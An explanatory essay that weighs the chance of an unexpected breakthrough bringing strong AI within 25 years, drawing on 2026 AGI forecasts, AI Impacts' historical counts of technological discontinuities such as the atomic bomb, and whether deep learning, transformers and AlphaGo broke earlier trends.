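# Could an unexpected breakthrough bring strong AI within 25 years, and how should a small chance of it be weighed?

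## What would count as a left-field breakthrough to strong AI?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. Many researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. (In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, but the current usage concerns only what a system can do.) People who expect strong AI disagree about when it will come and what kind of system it will be.

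The leading systems today are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict text, then refine it with further training, such as rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Companies have improved LLMs partly through better techniques and partly by using more compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

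In AI, a paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic design and a way of learning. LLMs form one paradigm, and the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, belonged to another.

On the on-trend route, laboratories reach strong AI by continuing to enlarge and refine the kind of system that leads today. A left-field breakthrough is a new method that current trends do not predict, that is not the main bet of the leading laboratories, and that makes strong AI possible much earlier than those trends suggest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in April 2026 that today's models still lacked continuous learning (they do not update their knowledge from new experience) and good enough memory, and by October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. If his engineers added both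 abilities to Gemini, Google's LLM, and the result was strong AI in 2029, that would be on-trend, because a leading laboratory had already named the missing pieces and its head had forecast the date. It would be a left-field breakthrough if LLMs were still decades from the goal and a small group trained a system of quite different design, on little text and a thousandth of the compute, that reached strong AI within a few years. Many possible inventions fall between these two cases, and nobody has a sharp rule for how different a design must be to count as a new paradigm.

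### Sudden, fast and soon

Arguments about surprise in AI often run together three properties of progress that can come apart.

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. The usual example is the atomic bomb, which in 1945 raised the explosive energy per kilogram of bomb by a factor of thousands, after centuries of slow improvement in chemical explosives.

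Progress can be fast and still predictable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of that length at 4 to 4.5 months. At four months, the length grows eightfold in a year. Yet the new models of early 2026 continued a trend that had held since 2024, so anyone could have roughly predicted their results by extending it.

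Strong AI could arrive soon through steady progress, without a left-field breakthrough, if little work remains. A crew that bores two metres of tunnel a day will finish in six days if twelve metres of rock remain.

A left-field breakthrough is sudden by definition, but it need not be soon. A new method that delivered strong AI in 2048, when the trend had pointed to 2090, would qualify. Strong AI built from LLMs in 2028 would be both fast and soon, and would shock many people, but it would not be left-field because it would continue an existing trend. People who watch a steep but regular trend can see strong AI coming, even if they have only months to act. The trend gives no such warning before a discontinuity, so any warning has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of what small research groups are trying.

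### From mid-century to the near term

In the 2010s, there was little to say about strong AI arriving early except that it would be a surprise. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 researchers from the major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Scott Alexander went through the answers on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2062. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about machines that could take over every *occupation*, which is nearly the same thing, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2139. Several respondents were almost certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. They placed AI research furthest off of the specific tasks listed, at about eighty years.

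So a typical expert of that decade expected ordinary progress to take until mid-century or a good deal longer, and someone who took strong AI by 2040 seriously was mostly imagining an idea that nobody had yet had. Mostly, not entirely: the same respondents put 10% on 2026, and some of that may have come from people who simply expected ordinary progress to be quick. (How often AI has in fact advanced by surprise is a separate matter.)

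Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared two later surveys by Grace's group. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task fell from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116. By early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate compute gave central estimates in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues trust the direction of this shift because quite different methods show it. They are much less sure of any particular date, because a change of wording within one definition can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years.

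An unexpected breakthrough used to be the main way strong AI could arrive early, but progress along current trends might now get there early without one.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts of when strong AI will arrive depend on who is asked and what exactly they are asked to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

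The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and 2047. It is tempting to read 2050 as the year by which the panel thinks AGI more likely than not, but the date applies only within the 80%. Multiplying through gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance passes one half somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

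The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks four times out of five. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Errors over eighteen months do not refute a forecast about 2050, but they do make the later dates less reliable.

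Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, runs two AGI questions with different criteria. For a "weakly general" system, the median forecast in June 2026 was June 2028, with the middle half of the distribution running from November 2026 to March 2032. The harder question, by Anthony (2020), had a median of June 2033 at the end of October 2025, with the middle half running from October 2028 to June 2045. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of that question on a play-money market, lists the criteria, which begin with a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio in which human judges try to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition for including a robotics test that an excellent remote worker might fail, and for leaving out working alone for long stretches and having new scientific insights.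 A system could therefore pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also tend to be unusually interested in AI, which may make their predicted dates earlier.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. They define this as AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is narrower than strong AI, and their closer equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance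 of that arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

These numbers are very new. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks investigating research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 a composite of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help to researchers, and was confident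 that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Lifland and colleagues derived from this a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. (METR had guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) They then extrapolated in several ways. Extending in a straight line the recent growth of "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report for their own work gave mid-2028. Their full simulation model gave February 2027, after they discarded every run that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. That earliest date looks the weakest. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a speed-up by now below 4%, so the filter keeps only a small share of runs from a model that had just predicted badly, and the group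 has only tentative ideas about why.

Outsiders cannot check much of the underlying evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and METR's staff thought that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that *if* the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

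Naam raises a more fundamental objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that real work is messier and that AI handles much shorter stretches of it. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But Naam has almost no data from Anthropic, and METR looked only at Anthropic, so each may be right about a different company.

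### One total, two routes

None of these figures separates strong AI by a new method from strong AI by way of LLMs. The separation needs a small piece of bookkeeping:

P(strong AI by 2051) = P(on-trend route arrives first, by 2051) + P(left-field method arrives first, by 2051)

Only one route can be "first", so the two probabilities on the right don't overlap and can be added. Subtracting their sum from 100% gives the chance of no strong AI by 2051.

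The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus asked for a date and left the method open, so their estimates cover every route to strong AI. Lifland and colleagues extend trends inside existing laboratories, so their estimate of 35% to 65% before 2028 applies almost entirely to the on-trend route. The upper end of that range exceeds the panel's 40% for all methods by 2050, and even the lower end would leave only about five points for every later year and every other method. The timing and wording of the panel's question may explain part of the gap. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, and it had to forecast agreement among its own members, which could lag behind the technology.

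LLMs might become superb researchers and invent an unfamiliar design that turns out to be strong AI. If this happened at about the time the trends suggest, it would count as on-trend however strange the design, because it would not be much earlier than expected. But if a small group used LLMs to find such a design while the trends still suggested that strong AI was decades away, that would be a left-field breakthrough.

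Because "earlier" means earlier than the trend, the probability of a left-field breakthrough depends heavily on how LLMs fare. If they reach strong AI in 2028, a rival method would have to appear almost at once to beat them, and ideas that researchers would have had in the 2030s would come too late to count. If LLMs stall, a new method has until 2051. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for the later dates include scarce training data at the top of the range of human ability, a lack of continuous learning that notes and scratchpads cannot make up for, and a worldwide shortage of compute from about 2028. He leaves a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2045 or never, and a left-field method would have the most time to arrive first in futures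 like those. A deliberate pause in training the largest LLMs would also give it more time, if the pause didn't restrict small-scale research.

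## How often do technologies jump far ahead of their trends?

Forecasts about LLMs give little idea of how likely a quite different method is to arrive decades early. The history of other technologies offers a rough starting point. The most detailed attempt to use it is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. Its main authors, Katja Grace (who also ran the surveys of AI researchers), Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, last revised it substantially in 2020.

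### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The group gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered between $50 and $500 for a good example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each technology they examined, they looked for something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and for enough old figures to draw a trend. They left out many suggestions because they could find no data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the tonnage of warships to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

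AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they turned a jump into years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the device is 95 years early:

size of jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ past progress per year − years since previous value

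Where growth was exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms, so it counts doublings instead of units. The researchers judged by eye whether a trend was straight or exponential. Because they subtract the years that have passed, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its trend in one step scores zero.

The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years ahead of trend and called those of at least a hundred years "large". Many of the jumps came in patchy or noisy data, where almost any new point would miss the trend line. So one researcher also judged whether each jump clearly broke from a well-established trend, and the group called those that did "robust".

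| | More than 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

A single event can push up several measures at once, and just ten events produced the 14 jumps that were both large and robust.

### The atomic bomb and nine others

The biggest of the ten jumps was the atomic bomb. The measure is how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of the explosive. Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500.

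A fourfold gain in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500, about eleven doublings, would take some 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact dates and figures and gives about 7,000 years. Other reasonable ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. Progress stayed faster than before, and by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT (Grace, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, 2015).

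Explosive power per dollar, by contrast, shows no sign of a sudden jump. In 2014 money, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate for the same blast cost $5,600. In 1946 an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the bombs built by then. AI Impacts warns that these figures are shaky (the bomb's price covers a complete weapon, while the price of TNT covers only the filling).

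Nuclear weapons brought such a large jump in explosive power because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there was no intermediate energy source for engineers to develop first. There was also hardly any build-up. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists didn't think such a bomb was plausible until about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent about 1% of a year's GDP on building it.

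The other nine events were:

| Event | Measure | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
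| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Much of this collection has little to do with new methods. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea, and its owners never managed to fill its holds. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and might have been able to build one earlier if it had wanted to.

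Aeroplanes and missiles were new methods, but they had been improving for years before they broke any Atlantic record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but it could not fly far enough to cross. When planes first flew the 1,600 miles across in 1919, they travelled at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in speed from missiles too, since a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all.

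The bomb and the superconductor look most like unexpected breakthroughs, because both came from discoveries that surprised specialists. Physicists had thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. So perhaps two of the 38 trends contain a large jump that came from an unexpected breakthrough, which is the kind that matters most here.

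Several celebrated inventions are missing from the list of jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which was already steep. The printing press caused no robust jump in the price or number of books, although the number produced in Western Europe afterward doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Such changes of pace were common. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump often signals more fast progress.

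### Measures that start from zero

The formula above counts the first of anything as an infinite number of years of progress. For example, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one when the first left the factory. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore treats such cases separately.

That looks like a serious omission, because strong AI would be the first of its kind. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to work up to that size from much smaller ones. Perhaps the first strong AI would likewise start high on some new measure, one that mattered far more than wingspan.

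AI Impacts replies that if a new technology matters, some older and broader measure should jump as well. A machine with a wholly new ability that transformed the economy would also transform people's ability to turn resources into profit, which they have been improving for a very long time. Similarly, the number of atomic bombs started from zero, but the first one was a jump in explosive power, which had a thousand-year record. People already pay for intellectual work, so a strong AI that suddenly did most of it would sharply change what that work costs.

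The reply works less well for estimating frequency, because it depends on somebody having recorded the broader measure. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures. It also needs at least two earlier figures before it can call anything a jump. Its record of flight speeds begins in 1903, so the invention of the aeroplane starts that trend and cannot count as a jump in it. Aeroplanes appear as a jump only in the Atlantic figures, sixteen years later. So the exclusion probably doesn't leave out many inventions that changed the world immediately, but it can leave out the moment when somebody found the method, which is the more useful date for anyone hoping for a warning.

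### From 38 trends to a base rate

A base rate is how often events of some kind have happened in comparable past cases. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large robust jump. That figure is not a base rate for technologies picked at random, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts describes it as something like an upper bound, but notes that it studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

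The 32% also covers each trend's whole recorded history, which in some cases runs to thousands of years. The average chance of a jump was about 0.1% per year for each trend, which compounds to about 2.5% over 25 years.

But 2.5% may be too low for modern times, since most of the jumps came after 1800. Grace counts nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of more than ten years. Spread over 38 trends and about 120 years, that is roughly 0.2% per trend per year, or 5% over 25 years. This estimate is crude, because it counts events rather than jumps and not every trend covers the whole period. It seems right to include the smaller jumps here, because strong AI in 2048 instead of 2090 would be 42 years early, which AI Impacts would not call a large jump.

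One can also count jumps per record rather than per year. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. If a field sets a new record every six months, it will set fifty in 25 years, and at 1.4% each, the chance of at least one such jump is about half. I doubt this estimate, because a field that sets records so often moves in smaller steps. But we can't tell from the data whether years or records are the right thing to count.

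Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. The task lengths that METR tracks have recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, the eleven doublings that separated the atomic bomb from earlier explosives would take less than four years, too small a jump for AI Impacts to record. A new method would need an almost absurdly large advantage to put AI thirty years ahead of such a trend, but if LLMs stalled and the trend went flat, a much more modest improvement could put it that far ahead. A base rate from ships and bridges therefore cannot simply carry over to AI, however one counts the jumps.

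### Does the choice of measure decide the answer?

The size of a jump depends largely on what is measured and which trend it is compared with. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The telegraph's 2,085-year jump therefore exists only for short messages. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its trend if ships grew exponentially, but the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

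Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three measures closest to overall value for money had none.

There is a plausible economic reason for this. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets might jump, but buyers would pay so much more for the new guns that value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that when people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones. Companies care intensely about how much intellectual work AI can do per dollar, so on this argument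 a jump in that measure should be less likely than the average suggests. The historical support is thin, however, because it rests on only three measures of value. Grace notes that these were especially hard to track, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

The argument also depends on people knowing that there is something to search for. Nobody invested steadily in atomic bombs during the 1920s, because hardly anyone thought they were possible.

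### A rougher survey

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had helped AI Impacts with its work on ships, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called the discontinuity "big" for 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including printing, aviation and radar.

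He then guessed that about a third of the 12 would survive a stricter investigation. That leaves four in 50, which he rounded to 10%. For technologies that had a big jump, he measured how long the jump took to come, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, or a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year.

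This is the same figure that AI Impacts found, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because Sempere seems to have borrowed his "third" from AI Impacts' 32%. He also admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them.

In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that the group had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had listed all eight as at least possible discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. The commenter also thought the rate for a single technology should be lower still, since some entries on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields with many chances for a discontinuity. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to prove much either way.

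Another commenter objected to the whole exercise because a few specialists may watch a technology improve smoothly for years while everyone else notices nothing and is shocked by the result. European ships improved gradually, for example, but to the Aztecs they appeared suddenly. The objection seems right about surprise, but it doesn't affect how early a technology arrives. Even if technologies rarely jump ahead of their trends, they could still often surprise people.

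Even a perfect count of such jumps would overstate the chance that an unexpected breakthrough brings strong AI, because it would include jumps at any point in a technology's development. A new method could put AI far ahead of its trend and still leave decades of work before strong AI.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the experts

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association. A cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported him as saying that experiments had shown hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times. Richard Rhodes, in *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, of his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, has him stepping off the kerb at Southampton Row the next morning and seeing how it might be done. (The date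 is uncertain. As the BBC's *A Point of View* explains, Szilard told the story in two versions, and the idea may not have come to him until October.)

Rutherford had been talking about hitting atoms with accelerated protons. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, so most protons miss, and the accelerator uses far more energy than the few hits release. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context and cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew more than the famous phrase suggests.

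Szilard thought of neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. They have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a neutron could split something off a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could set off two more reactions, then four, and the process would sustain itself without an accelerator. Szilard patented the idea, but he did not know of any element that would behave this way. According to Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, fission was discovered five years after Szilard had the idea, the first self-sustaining reaction came after nine years, and the bomb after twelve.

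Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was unlikely less than four years before he was running the first reactor. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells a 1939 conversation in which the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, he explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%, which Rabi did not consider remote.

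Rutherford was right about protons. His mistake, if he made one, was letting a valid argument against one method seem to rule out all of them. Similarly, showing that LLMs cannot become strong AI would not show that strong AI is far off. Fermi's 10% estimate is harder to fault, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and one such event cannot show that the estimate was too low.

We can't use the story to estimate how often experts are wrong in this way, because people retell it for how quickly the dismissal failed. Physicists have also been dismissing perpetual motion machines for well over a century, but people rarely tell stories about dismissals that hold up. To get a frequency, someone would have to collect expert dismissals without knowing how they turned out, and then count how many failed within, say, 25 years.

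## Has AI itself advanced by unexpected leaps?

AI researchers' seventy-year record of inventing new methods is a closer guide to the next one than the histories of ships or explosives. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. We know a fair amount about who worked on each of the last four and how long each took to matter.

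### Four methods and their delays

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers. A procedure called backpropagation starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards, one layer at a time, to find how each adjustable number should change. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised it in 1986. By the mid-1990s banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the networks did badly on larger and more complicated images, and many researchers moved on. A student who took Princeton's AI course in autumn 2008 came away thinking neural networks were a backwater.

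In the same building, Fei-Fei Li was building ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. A mentor had told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". From 2010 she ran a yearly competition on part of it, and for the first two years the winners used a method other than neural networks and barely improved on existing work. In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards. It beat the previous winner by ten percentage points. Within months Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed.

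Little in AlexNet's design was new. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. In the 1990s nobody had the chips or the labelled pictures to train anything so large. One reader of the Understanding AI article commented that the sceptics had therefore been right, since the parts did not work until somebody combined them. That seems fair, but there had been an early sign of success in 2009, when Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser on Nvidia's graphics cards. The results were so good that he told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy the cards.

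Specialists took up the transformer quickly, and it was never marginal in the same way. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 as a better method of machine translation. The usual network for text was then the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads words one at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. ChatGPT came five years later, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to the time it took to scale transformers up.

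ChatGPT also depended on training with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the LLM towards answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of this method in 2017, for simulated robots and video games. OpenAI released InstructGPT, an LLM trained this way, in January 2022, and ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT astonished the public, but software developers had been able to pay for access to GPT-3.5, the model family behind it, since March.

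The advance in reasoning began in early 2022, when Google researchers found that LLMs solve more mathematics problems if a prompt leads them to write out the intermediate steps. OpenAI later trained models to do this at length by rewarding correct final answers, and released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model four months later.

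| Method | Main idea published | Result that made it famous | Delay | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | 26 years | A university group working on an unfashionable idea |
| Transformer | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | Google |
| Human feedback | 2017 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Long reasoning | 2022 | o1, 2024 | 2 to 3 years | Google, then OpenAI |

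Only deep learning looks much like a breakthrough from an unexpected source. The other three came from companies already among the leaders, and two of them refined LLMs rather than replacing them. The delays get shorter down the table, but four hand-picked cases are too few to establish a trend, and some of the dates are debatable. For example, measuring deep learning's delay from Hinton's 2009 speech-recognition results would cut it from 26 years to three.

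### Did the measured trends jump?

The methods arrived at distinct moments, so AI's performance might have jumped when they did. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in chess and image recognition. As it had for other technologies, it measured any jump in years of past progress.

The chess data come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs from thousands of games played on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The largest it mentions was four years, in 2008, though AI Impacts elsewhere puts this jump at slightly more than five years and dates it to 2007. The association had switched to faster computers just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists kept their old hardware and also jumped, so the faster computers and the new program both seem to have contributed.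 AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to better than any human.

AlexNet's jump was about the same size. It mislabelled 16.4% of the competition's images, and nobody had got below 25% in the two previous years. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was three years of progress at once if the error rate had been falling linearly, four if it had been falling exponentially, and six if its reciprocal had been rising linearly. The earlier results covered only two years and fit any of these curves, so the estimates are unreliable. Still, all three are below ten years, even though AlexNet was probably the most important surprise in modern AI.

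Go is the most disputed case. In late 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Rémi Coulom, who designed the leading program Crazy Stone, had thought that success was another decade away. But when Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, went through the evidence on the eve of the Lee match, he found several reasons to be less surprised:

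- The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. A version with 48 processors and a single graphics processor was only slightly better than Crazy Stone, if that.
- DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. Facebook had one or two, and even so their program had improved by two or three amateur grades within a few months.
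- Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. He was one year off.

Brundage guessed that AlphaGo came perhaps a few years ahead of a trend set by small teams with small computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that AI could advance very suddenly, draws the opposite lesson. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he writes that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go.

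Both accounts accept that AlphaGo was well ahead of earlier programs without much new science. Its new ideas did matter, since its networks beat all earlier programs even without the search through future moves that those programs relied on. But Brundage's figures show that, with the same basic design, extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. A field can therefore jump ahead when a rich company suddenly takes an interest in it. This is unlikely to produce a surprise in LLMs, which already get enormous budgets, but it still could in neglected methods.

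The broadest measure of recent progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's data on frontier models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length.

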